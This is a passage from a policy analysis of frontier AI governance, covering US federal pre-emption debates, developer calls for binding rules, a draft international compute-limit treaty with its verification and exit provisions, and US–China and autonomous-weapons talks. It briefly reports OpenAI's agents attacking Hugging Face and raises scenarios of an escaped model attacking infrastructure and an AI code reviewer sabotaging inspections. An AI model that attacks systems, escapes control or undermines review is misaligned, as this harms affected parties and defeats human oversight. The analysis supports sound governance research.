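Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by a former federal official, makes a more moderate case for pre-emption. It would block some kinds of state AI law for three years while requiring frontier developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Courts could still make companies pay for harm under ordinary liability law. The pause would give lawmakers time to learn, but three years is a long time when developers release new models every few months, and courts award compensation only after harm has occurred.

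Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state laws and make companies' existing practices look responsible. They compare such a law to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. A federal law that set only minimum standards would leave stronger state laws in place, but it would give up most of the uniformity that companies want.

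### Why do some developers ask for binding rules?

In 2025, OpenAI wanted any federal requirements on AI companies to be entirely voluntary, according to Brennan and colleagues. On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national rules (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). The attack, a serious accident, may have taught OpenAI something about the danger, but it may also have led the company to expect regulation and want a say in it.

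Anthropic moved earlier. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the dangers had become clear enough to go beyond transparency. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with these main requirements:

- A qualified outside body must test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
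- The government can block or reverse a release if the tests reveal unacceptable risks in those areas.
- Developers must protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The Fable 5 directive, issued the same month with few specific reasons, made that condition look sensible.

Mandatory tests may achieve little if the testing agency cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block their release. Developers could also go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If, for example, CAISI could evaluate four models a quarter and developers submitted six, two could be released untested without anyone breaking the law.

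Amodei's November proposal went further by also letting regulators block a model's training or internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began either one. These requirements would cover the period before release, which release rules miss. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

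Amodei also wants the law to control the pace of development by blocking models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. But he would let an agency set the levels, and he suggests no figures. Capability is also hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for AI research.

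A developer can rationally want a law that restricts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that binds every developer can raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3. Amodei makes a related argument that voluntary rules are not enough because one company's failure to comply could endanger the public. A law would also remove most of the antitrust risk of developers slowing down together.

Critics doubt that Anthropic means it. In June, Sacks mocked the company for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead, writing that it wanted "the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, argued the same month that Anthropic didn't plan to pause and was talking about it to help its share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Marcus's charge is weakened by the fact that Anthropic gave something up by delaying pretraining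 in November, after the sale. But the delay lasted six weeks, much less than a law could require.

Other critics want a stricter law than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks a careless company could easily write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed very little.

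### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", but he has also opened an investigation into several of them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he and Trump want strict enforcement of existing laws. Such enforcement would punish deception and compensate some victims, but it gives no agency clear power to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm.

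Anthropic's proposals provide some evidence against the suspicion that it wants regulation to protect it from competition. The rules would exempt smaller companies. Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption and says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competition would be more likely to ask for one lenient national rule and immunity for those that follow it. But he also supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors regardless of their safety practices.

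A challenger would also lose its exemption just as it began to catch up. It would then have to pay for evaluators and stronger security, and wait before using its best model for research, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had built their lead under looser rules.

The effect of the waiting period would depend on how regulators define a "much more capable" model, which Amodei's outline doesn't settle. If they compared each new model with the best one any company had already built, mainly the leader would have to wait, and a rival three months behind could close much of the gap in 90 days. If they compared it with the company's own previous model, the rival would have to wait too, which would help preserve the leader's advantage.

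Ferguson's warning is a good reason to keep the leading companies from setting the thresholds or choosing lenient inspectors. Anthropic's June framework addresses part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

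## Could an AI treaty be verified, and how would it end?

A national law can't stop a developer in another country, so some researchers want a treaty. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

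### What the draft would forbid

The main limits depend on how much compute a developer uses for training:

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

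The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have banned it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose a low compute limit to leave a margin for error because capabilities are hard to forecast.

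The compute limits would gradually fail if better methods produced more capable models from the same compute. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Scientists could still use AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

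Governments could reach the full treaty gradually. Scher and colleagues sketch a route that begins with a joint declaration and early tracking of chips. The two countries would then exchange yearly confidential reports and warn each other of large training runs. Later, they would test inspections and negotiate the limits. But delay would make a fixed limit less effective, because the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, if the early stages took three years, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now, and the limit would have to be much lower to have its original effect.

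### Finding the chips

Inspectors need to know where a chip is before they can check what it is doing. The draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and to keep it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each draws 700 watts and, on fairly optimistic assumptions, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in training.

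| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Power drawn by the chips | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 70 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 |

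The largest sites are easy to find because satellites can detect their buildings, electrical substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 chips. Smaller clusters use less power, and one with 16 chips draws about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Finding them would take sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and ordinary police work.

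The draft's timetable is inconsistent. Its main text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster and move it into an approved facility, but the estimate in an appendix is two years for the smallest clusters. The two-year estimate seems more realistic.

Even a thorough search could miss a dangerous number of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99% of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 could reach the banned level in 28 hours once somebody connected them.

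New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted uses, such as running an existing model, from training a new one. The owner would declare what its chips were doing. Inspectors could compare this with the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so slow connections would prevent large-scale training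 but still let people use existing models. If none of these measures gave inspectors enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Inspectors would need to be on site at first, because owners could probably tamper with remote monitoring. Secure monitoring built into chips might take another two to five years to develop. Military and intelligence sites could receive fewer physical visits and more automated checks. Governments might not sign without this concession, but a government that planned to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites.

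### What counting compute misses

If methods kept improving threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. An unregistered 16-chip cluster could then produce it in a week. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

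Much of this research is too small to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, half the size of the smallest cluster that the treaty would register. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to know whether a method works at scale needs more chips and becomes easier to detect.

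Scher guesses that making the research illegal would also deter people, cutting research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is far from certain, the hundredfold fall in compute would take about 42 years instead of four with effort at 10%. The treaty's lifespan may therefore depend more on whether researchers obey the ban than on how many small clusters inspectors find.

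Internal deployment is harder to control, because a company could use an existing model to do the banned research, and from outside this would look like any other use of the model. Scher and colleagues thought models in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment is out of date, since by November 2026 METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own threshold for accelerating AI research.

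Inspectors could require automated filters to scan all of a model's inputs and outputs. Users might disguise their research, though, and running a model takes so few chips that the filters would have to cover almost every cluster in the world. Another option is to make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and software, which has a poor record.

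### Three ways to check on research

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve apply to known AI organisations, five are for checking registered chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from being developed or spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28, such as having national leaders emphasise that the rules matter, aren't verification in the usual sense. He considers the following three among the most useful.

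**Whistleblowers.** A treaty could offer anonymous ways to report a secret project, rewards, and asylum for the informant's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Larger projects are more likely to be reported. If each staff member had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, compared with 10% for a project with ten people. If AI did most of the research, a project might need no more than ten people. Governments may also dislike a scheme that pays their citizens to inform on them.

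**Automated code review.** An AI system would read all the code at an organisation that might do banned research, and report only likely violations. Human inspectors would then see few trade secrets, which would reduce the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, where inspections reveal too much. But inspectors would have to confirm that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. They would also need evidence that the system was competent and not trying to sabotage the review.

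**Review of training methods.** Anyone who wanted to train a model on a registered cluster would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check it for relevant methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but using it on a large registered cluster would risk exposure. The review can't catch a team that does all its research and training on hidden chips. Inspectors could also miss a new method that was well disguised.

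Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for all these methods. A secret project today needs both chips and rare experts, but once AI can do the research, chips may be enough.

### What inspectors could do under earlier treaties

| Regime | What inspectors could examine | Strongest power | How often inspectors used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Declared nuclear material and facilities; nearly any location in countries that accept an Additional Protocol | Special inspection beyond the usual sites | Very rarely; Romania invited one in 1992 and North Korea refused one in 1993 |
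| START I | Declared nuclear missiles, bases and related sites | Permanent monitoring of certain missile factories | Continuously at those factories, alongside hundreds of other inspections in the first few years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared chemical sites, and any other site through a challenge inspection | Short-notice challenge inspection, which the host cannot refuse | Never |

The IAEA verifies that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. As Baker explains, its inspectors count and measure material at declared sites, and aim for a 90–95% chance of catching a diversion of the most sensitive kinds of material. These inspections did little to reveal secret sites, and Iraq used such sites to come close to building a bomb by the early 1990s. The agency then introduced Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit suspicious places much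 more easily. More than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) members without nuclear weapons have accepted one.

Inspectors still often need others to tell them where to look. The IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, and Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The AI draft therefore gives American and Chinese intelligence a central role and requires that both governments receive everything the technical body learns.

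START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other at short notice. At certain factories, inspectors kept watch around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent monitoring. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. Inspections that work well can therefore stop when relations worsen, which is when the other side most needs them.

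No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may deter some cheating, but it didn't deter Syria, which used chemical weapons and lost some of its rights under the convention. Governments may be reluctant to request one because they could expose their spies, or embarrass themselves if inspectors found nothing.

The AI draft borrows the term "challenge inspection" but weakens the power. The Executive Council must unanimously approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

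Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems, which is encouraging, although nobody would know about a violation that every inspector missed. Nuclear work is easier to trace than AI work, because an inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles months after the work took place. Under the draft AI treaty, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. It could not empty a large data centre in that time, but a researcher could copy a small project to a portable drive and erase the original in minutes.

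### Responding to a violation

A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. Because the council would decide by consensus, it could not find the United States or China in violation unless that country agreed.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. That member could sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it later. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond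 with. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres might not be believable, and carrying it out could start a much larger war.

### Why the exit rule matters

Governments are less likely to join a treaty they can never leave, and those that feel trapped in one are more likely to cheat. But if leaving is too easy, each member has to prepare for the others to leave.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit rules of arms and environmental treaties, including START, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None of these treaties specifies when its purpose is fulfilled. Their exit rules mostly deal with members that want to leave early, often by allowing withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. The lack of an end condition matters less for a ban on biological weapons, because its members don't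 expect to want the weapons back. Most people who propose an AI limit expect to lift it one day, so they need to agree on how to tell when to do so.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safe. Developers would also have less reason for restraint as the date approached, because by the last day they would have no future cooperation left to lose. Those who expected the limit to expire would prepare to race, as the Soviet Union presumably did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

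Finke considers several substantive conditions for ending the limit, all with drawbacks. A few years without AI accidents would show little about the safety of more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one. An expert panel might set the right standard, but governments may not let it decide for them. Waiting for a single global AI project would give any country indispensable to that project great influence over whether the limit ever ended.

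He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The compute limit would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

This would give them time to learn. But if the limit lapses unless everyone agrees to extend it, a government that wants to race can end it by rejecting every proposal. If the limit instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that never wanted it lifted could keep it in place the same way.

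### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. For example, if a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and started building a data centre for them, he would want members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

He assumes that the limit is roughly what a single US data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a data centre on the scale of a gigawatt is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four. If a member gives notice on the day the outsider starts building at that speed, it is free to train when the outsider finishes. In general,

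notice period ≤ construction time − time taken to notice the construction.

If the members took a month to notice, the notice period should therefore be three months. With a 12-month notice period, the treaty would still bind them for eight months after the outsider finished. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, so eight months could be enough to lose a lead of that size.

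A notice period of four months is fairly short but not unusual. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 24 (28%) have a notice period of four months or less.

The calculation doesn't suit the much lower limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A thousand H100s can reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, so an outsider wouldn't have to build a huge data centre first. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites would take less time to build. A short notice period also helps a member that leaves to race, since the others have less time to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

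Scher and colleagues worry more about that kind of withdrawal. Their treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its registered chips. Other countries could still attack its AI projects afterwards. These terms discourage leaving, but they would also make a cautious government hesitate to join.

### Would it work, and at what cost?

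One objection is that honest countries would stop while cheats carried on in secret. Defenders can reply that the treaty only has to catch dangerous projects in time, and that a project would have to evade satellites, sales records, informers and spies all at once. This reply is convincing for large training runs, but much less so for a few people working on better algorithms. Baker adds that strong nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system that governments can quickly expand. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since he estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022.

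Inspections would also intrude on companies, governments and individuals. Companies and governments fear exposing trade and military secrets. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and thinks AI inspections could become acceptable if engineers developed ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Checking research would intrude more on individuals, because officials might question scientists, follow their careers and monitor their computers. Scher estimates that this could affect tens of thousands of people, and warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression. He favours automated checks that involve a person only when something looks suspicious. The draft also lets a researcher's own government supervise foreign interviews, which doesn't protect a researcher who fears that government.

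The treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China could amend it for everyone, and a company in any member country would need permission from both to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence, which would be worse. This argument is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it, but for someone who thinks it is distant, the treaty's new powers are the more immediate danger. The argument also doesn't justify giving only two countries a veto, though the draft would allow others to join the council later.

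## Do governments want a binding AI agreement?

Most governments want to discuss dangerous AI, but the United States and China, which any serious treaty would need, have not agreed to limit it. In November 2026, President Trump rejected global AI regulation, while President Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination without proposing a specific limit. Many smaller states want binding international rules, but so far they have focused mainly on weapons.

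| Government | What it supports | Position on binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A dialogue and an incident channel with China | Opposes global AI regulation and binding rules on autonomous weapons |
| China | Dialogue with Washington and a central role for the UN | Wants AI to stay under human control, but has named no limit |
| European Union | Its own AI Act and a European convention on AI | Binds companies in its own market |
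| Russia | Further talks on autonomous weapons, by consensus | Led the resistance to binding rules on them |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Formal negotiations on autonomous weapons | Want a binding treaty on them |

### What each side has said

Trump set out the American position on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he called AI almost entirely positive, with some dangers that require care, and said the United States would not let global regulation control or stifle it. This position fits his belief that America is ahead, since a limit would hold back the leading country most.

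The United States signs agreements that protect its lead in AI. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. The National, an Emirati newspaper, describes the declaration as a commitment to protect the sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI. This commitment makes AI harder to steal but doesn't restrict what the signatories build.

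China's foreign ministry called its AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither position commits China to stopping anything. Browne (2026) argues in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that Beijing would see an arms control deal on powerful models as containment. A freeze at today's level would keep Chinese developers behind American ones while it lasted.

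The European Union has gone furthest in accepting binding rules. According to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, it ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI, in May 2026, but too few others have ratified the convention for it to take effect. The convention sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so even in force it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

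Many developing countries have worried more about being shut out of AI than about its dangers. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access. They feared another Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but bars its other members from having them. Dwan thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give the United States and China vetoes, which would revive developing countries' suspicion.

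### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments describe the agreement in similar terms but use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". The American name can give the false impression that the talks concern only machines far smarter than people.

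The governments also disagree about which AI talks were their first. American officials described the November talks as the first, but China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI alongside trade may suit China, which also wants the United States to sell it better chips.

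The November exchange took place if a discussion between the two leaders counts as one. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It's unclear whether officials held a separate session or exchanged any testing methods.

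Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version leaves room for disagreement about which actions are major. It is also in tension with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

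The incident channel could be useful even without any limit. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) suggests that such emergency measures may be the minimum rivals can agree on while wider rules take years. Arms-control specialists call them confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that these lower risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed reductions.

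Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. A government may also prefer not to send a warning, because it would reveal what its models can do and that somebody lost control of them. A government would have more to hide than Google, which took four months to disclose its own break-ins.

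### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They failed to agree on treaty negotiations at their 2021 review conference, with Russia, India and the United States among the doubters, according to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”*.

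Pressure had grown by the next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. The month before, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of the year, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Delegates in Geneva disagreed on four main points:

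- **Legal force.** About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and France looked for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures.
- **Speed.** The seven states in the table wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed five years.
- **Scope.** The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.
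- **Procedure.** Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates into informal meetings. It later demanded changes to unrelated parts of the report, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

The talks ended before dawn on 21 November, the day after Bessent described the agreement on human control. The members adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, and a group of government experts will recommend which it should be. States that want a treaty and states that reject one could therefore accept the same text.

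Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remains possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The campaigners seem closer to the truth, because although the new mandate commits members to drafting something, the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

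The consensus rule matters more here than how many states support a rule. About 100 states wanted one, and 86 votes would be enough if two-thirds of the members could adopt it. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for that. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 five European countries bordering Russia decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion and Russia had never given up its mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could fail in the same way.

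### Why weapons talks differ from talks on general models

A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict one use of AI, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict the technology behind thousands of uses. Brazil, Mexico and Panama can therefore oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything they need for development, but a cap on general models might deny them better medicine or software. The weapons talks also build on the laws of war, which already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no comparable body of law limits how capable a model may be.

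Private companies add another difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. An army can promise not to field a weapon because it controls its own forces. A government needs power over its companies to promise that nobody will train a model above some level, and the US government has so far mostly declined to seek that power.

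However, the incentives may favour an agreement on general models. A drone that attacks without waiting for a human helps its owner and hurts the enemy, so rival states face something close to the prisoner's dilemma. A model that escapes control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. If leaders believe this, they are closer to the assurance game, where trust can be enough for states to cooperate. The failure in Geneva is therefore strong evidence that military powers resist limits on useful weapons, but weaker evidence that they would reject a limit on models nobody can control.

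### Is a treaty realistic?

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from AI companies' own leaders make international legal efforts urgent. The German law professor Silja Vöneky makes a fuller case for such efforts in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*. She argues that human rights law obliges states to protect life, and therefore to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unknown. She also thinks lawyers could readily turn an agreed goal into a treaty, and cites the Antarctic Treaty, whose members keep the continent free of military activity and accept unannounced inspections of their research stations.

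Vöneky's first premise gives states a reason to regulate AI, but no court can make them sign a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty was also easier to agree on than an AI treaty would be. Its members gave up little when they signed in 1959, because none of them depended on weapons in Antarctica, and inspecting a remote research station reveals few secrets. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow. Vöneky acknowledges that the political will for an AI treaty is missing, and the sceptics start from the same point.

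Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, sets three conditions for an agreement on AI. The parties must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They must also all agree that it needs addressing, and there must be few of them. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing, and might join talks mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

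His third condition is the most convincing. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of vetoing an agreement, the chance of at least one veto would be 72%, compared with 3% for three states. The first condition is closer to being met than it was when he wrote in August, because both governments have now named AI incidents and loss of human control as shared concerns. The second has not been met, because neither government has said that the danger requires a limit. History suggests that a crisis may not be necessary. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, though that pause collapsed and the 1963 treaty came after the crisis.

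Lewis is less persuasive on biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to stop people from using AI to make them would be unrealistic, partly because ordinary equipment can make germs, and negotiators once considered restricting even breweries. He also argues that such weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. He claims that nobody has used one apart from two small attacks, but Japan's army spread plague among Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and anthrax sent by post killed five Americans in 2001. Fear of infection may deter a government, but it is much less likely to deter a terrorist who expects to die. It is also unclear whether AI makes such weapons easier to use, and several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule it out.

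Both sides could be right about different agreements. A global ban on dangerous biological knowledge would be very hard to enforce, whereas a promise by a few governments to test their most capable models for such knowledge before release would need far less inspection. Bessent's plan to share testing methods is a small step towards such a promise.

### Who is pushing for an agreement?

Some of the pressure comes from the people who build AI. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers included some of Anthropic's senior leaders. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports his view that fear of rivals keeps even worried developers from slowing down. That fear is a good reason for employees to ask governments for a common limit,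 though their signatures don't bind their employers or any state.

Others have asked for specific institutions or bans. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for independent verification of what AI systems can do. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban, arguing that testing before release is not enough because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than humans. An agency could begin with research and incident reports, which require little from the major powers, while a ban would need their consent from the start.

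Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a way to act without that consent. As PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises it, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit AI products to their combined market only if developers accepted pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and try to agree on international red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

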